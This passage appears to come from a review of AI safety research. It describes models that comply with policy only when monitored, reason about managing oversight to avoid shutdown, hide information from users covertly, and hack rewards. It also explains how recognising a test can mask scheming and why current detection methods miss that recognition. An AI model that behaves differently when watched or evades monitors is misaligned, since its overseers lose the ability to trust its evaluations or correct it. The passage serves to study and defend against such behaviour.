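The regression model does not explain why Gemma-3-4B learned to answer Michael in German without any clean data when it was trained on 50,000 or more bad examples. The misalignment experiment also covers only one small model, and the rise from 6.7% to 15.7% is modest. But any increase matters to a developer who screens each dataset separately. Bad examples that look ineffective on their own may become effective when combined with good ones, and a test under the ordinary assistant prompt would still show no misbehaviour.

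### Training away the difference

Once a developer knows the cue, removing its effect can take little training data. Gautam and colleagues trained three models on dangerous sports advice with an inoculation prompt. The models' answers were almost never misaligned without the prompt, but 28.9% to 40.4% were misaligned when it was present. The researchers then collected about 200 of each model's answers without the prompt and trained that model to give the same answers with the prompt present. This consistency training brought misaligned answers close to zero in all three models. The same amount of ordinary instruction training removed only part of the effect.

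The remedy also worked for paraphrases and indirect versions of the prompt, which then drew misaligned answers at most 4% of the time. The main exception was a system prompt that openly asked for a malicious assistant. The developers in this experiment had written the cue themselves, but someone who did not know that fish had become a cue would not know which pairs of prompts to use.

The wider tests by Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training does not by itself remove a model's reliance on unknown cues. The two methods most like the one above reduced emergent misalignment by about 17 percentage points, and each helped in 19 of 20 runs. Five other methods reduced it in 72% of runs. Some of the models had also learned a false cue, a word in restaurant reviews that appeared with particular ratings in the training data. The five methods reduced reliance on this word in only half of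 the runs, as expected by chance, and one of the two stronger methods increased it by an average of 9.5 points.

Africa and Mani also found that much of the effect did not require consistency. Training models on their own most likely answers reduced emergent misalignment in 80% of runs, though by less than a point on average. Reward hacking sometimes rose in their larger models but fell in the smaller ones, though the results for the larger models come from one run per setting.

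### Good behaviour under observation

Signs that someone is watching can also act as a cue. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) studied this with Kimi K2.6 in *Training Natural Schemers*. They first gave the model a strong aim of helping as many people as possible, a habit of treating rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how monitoring works. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in three settings where company policy conflicted with the user's interests. In one, a sales assistant had to recommend a paid plan to customers who needed only the free one.

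Every training episode was monitored, and the model could find this out. A model that always follows the policy therefore earns the same reward as one that follows it only when watched, so the reward does not favour the first. Before reinforcement learning, the model followed the policy 1 to 18 percentage points more often with monitoring than without it, and afterwards the gap was 43 to 95 points. In at least 92% of the cases where it complied under monitoring, the model treated oversight in its written reasoning as something to manage, for example by noting that a violation could get it shut down and leave future users without help.

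This result depends on the earlier training. A control model without the added aims and habits developed no such gap in two of the three settings. In the third it developed some gap, but its reasoning was about following the policy. The full effect appeared in one Qwen model, partly in another, and not in the Nemotron models. Reinforcement learning amplified a tendency the researchers had installed. Here the model's unwatched behaviour was kinder to the customer than the policy was, but a model with worse aims could earn the same reward in the same way.

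This problem makes it hard to interpret one of the best-known attempts to train deception out of a model. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained models not to pursue hidden aims while appearing to comply (scheming). Covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information from the user, fell sharply after the training, but the models also recognised more often that they were being tested.

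Suppose a model recognises a test in a share $t$ of cases, acts covertly at rate $r_1$ when it does and at rate $r_0$ when it doesn't. The test measures

$$r = t\,r_1 + (1-t)\,r_0$$

If models behave better when they recognise a test, $r_1$ is lower than $r_0$, and the measured rate can fall because $t$ rises. The invented figures below show two kinds of training with the same test result:

| | Recognises the test ($t$) | Covert when it does ($r_1$) | Covert when it doesn't ($r_0$) | Measured rate ($r$) |
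|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 15% | 12.4% |
| Training that only improved recognition | 80% | 2% | 15% | 4.6% |
| Training that reduced covert action | 20% | 0.6% | 5.6% | 4.6% |

In both cases a developer would report that covert actions had fallen by almost two-thirds. But in real use, where a model would seldom think it was being tested, a model given the first kind of training would still act covertly about 15% of the time, as before training, while the second kind would have reduced the rate to 5.6%.

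Direct evidence shows that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schoen and colleagues changed the rate of covert actions by adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic, whose researchers suppressed such thoughts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios built to tempt it. But Donnelly and colleagues also cite an experiment on open reasoning models in which adding or removing these thoughts had small effects at most. Recognition probably explains some of the fall in covert actions, but these results don't establish how much.

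Separating the two explanations would require measuring $t$, and counting how often a model mentions a test gives only a lower bound. When the UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Counting only unprompted mentions would therefore have suggested that the newer model noticed tests less often.

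Asking a model afterwards whether it recognised a test may prompt a suspicion that it did not have while it was working. Donnelly and colleagues therefore tried to detect recognition from a model's internal activations. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to print a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried three families of existing methods, none of which reliably predicted the symbol before it appeared.

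The task should have been fairly easy, because the model mostly responded to obvious exam questions. It printed the symbol on 99.7% of items from a standard multiple-choice test but on only 5% of the harmful requests in a well-known set. Methods that miss this kind of recognition are unlikely to detect when a model has noticed subtler signs of a test, such as an invented company or a file placed where the model will easily find it.
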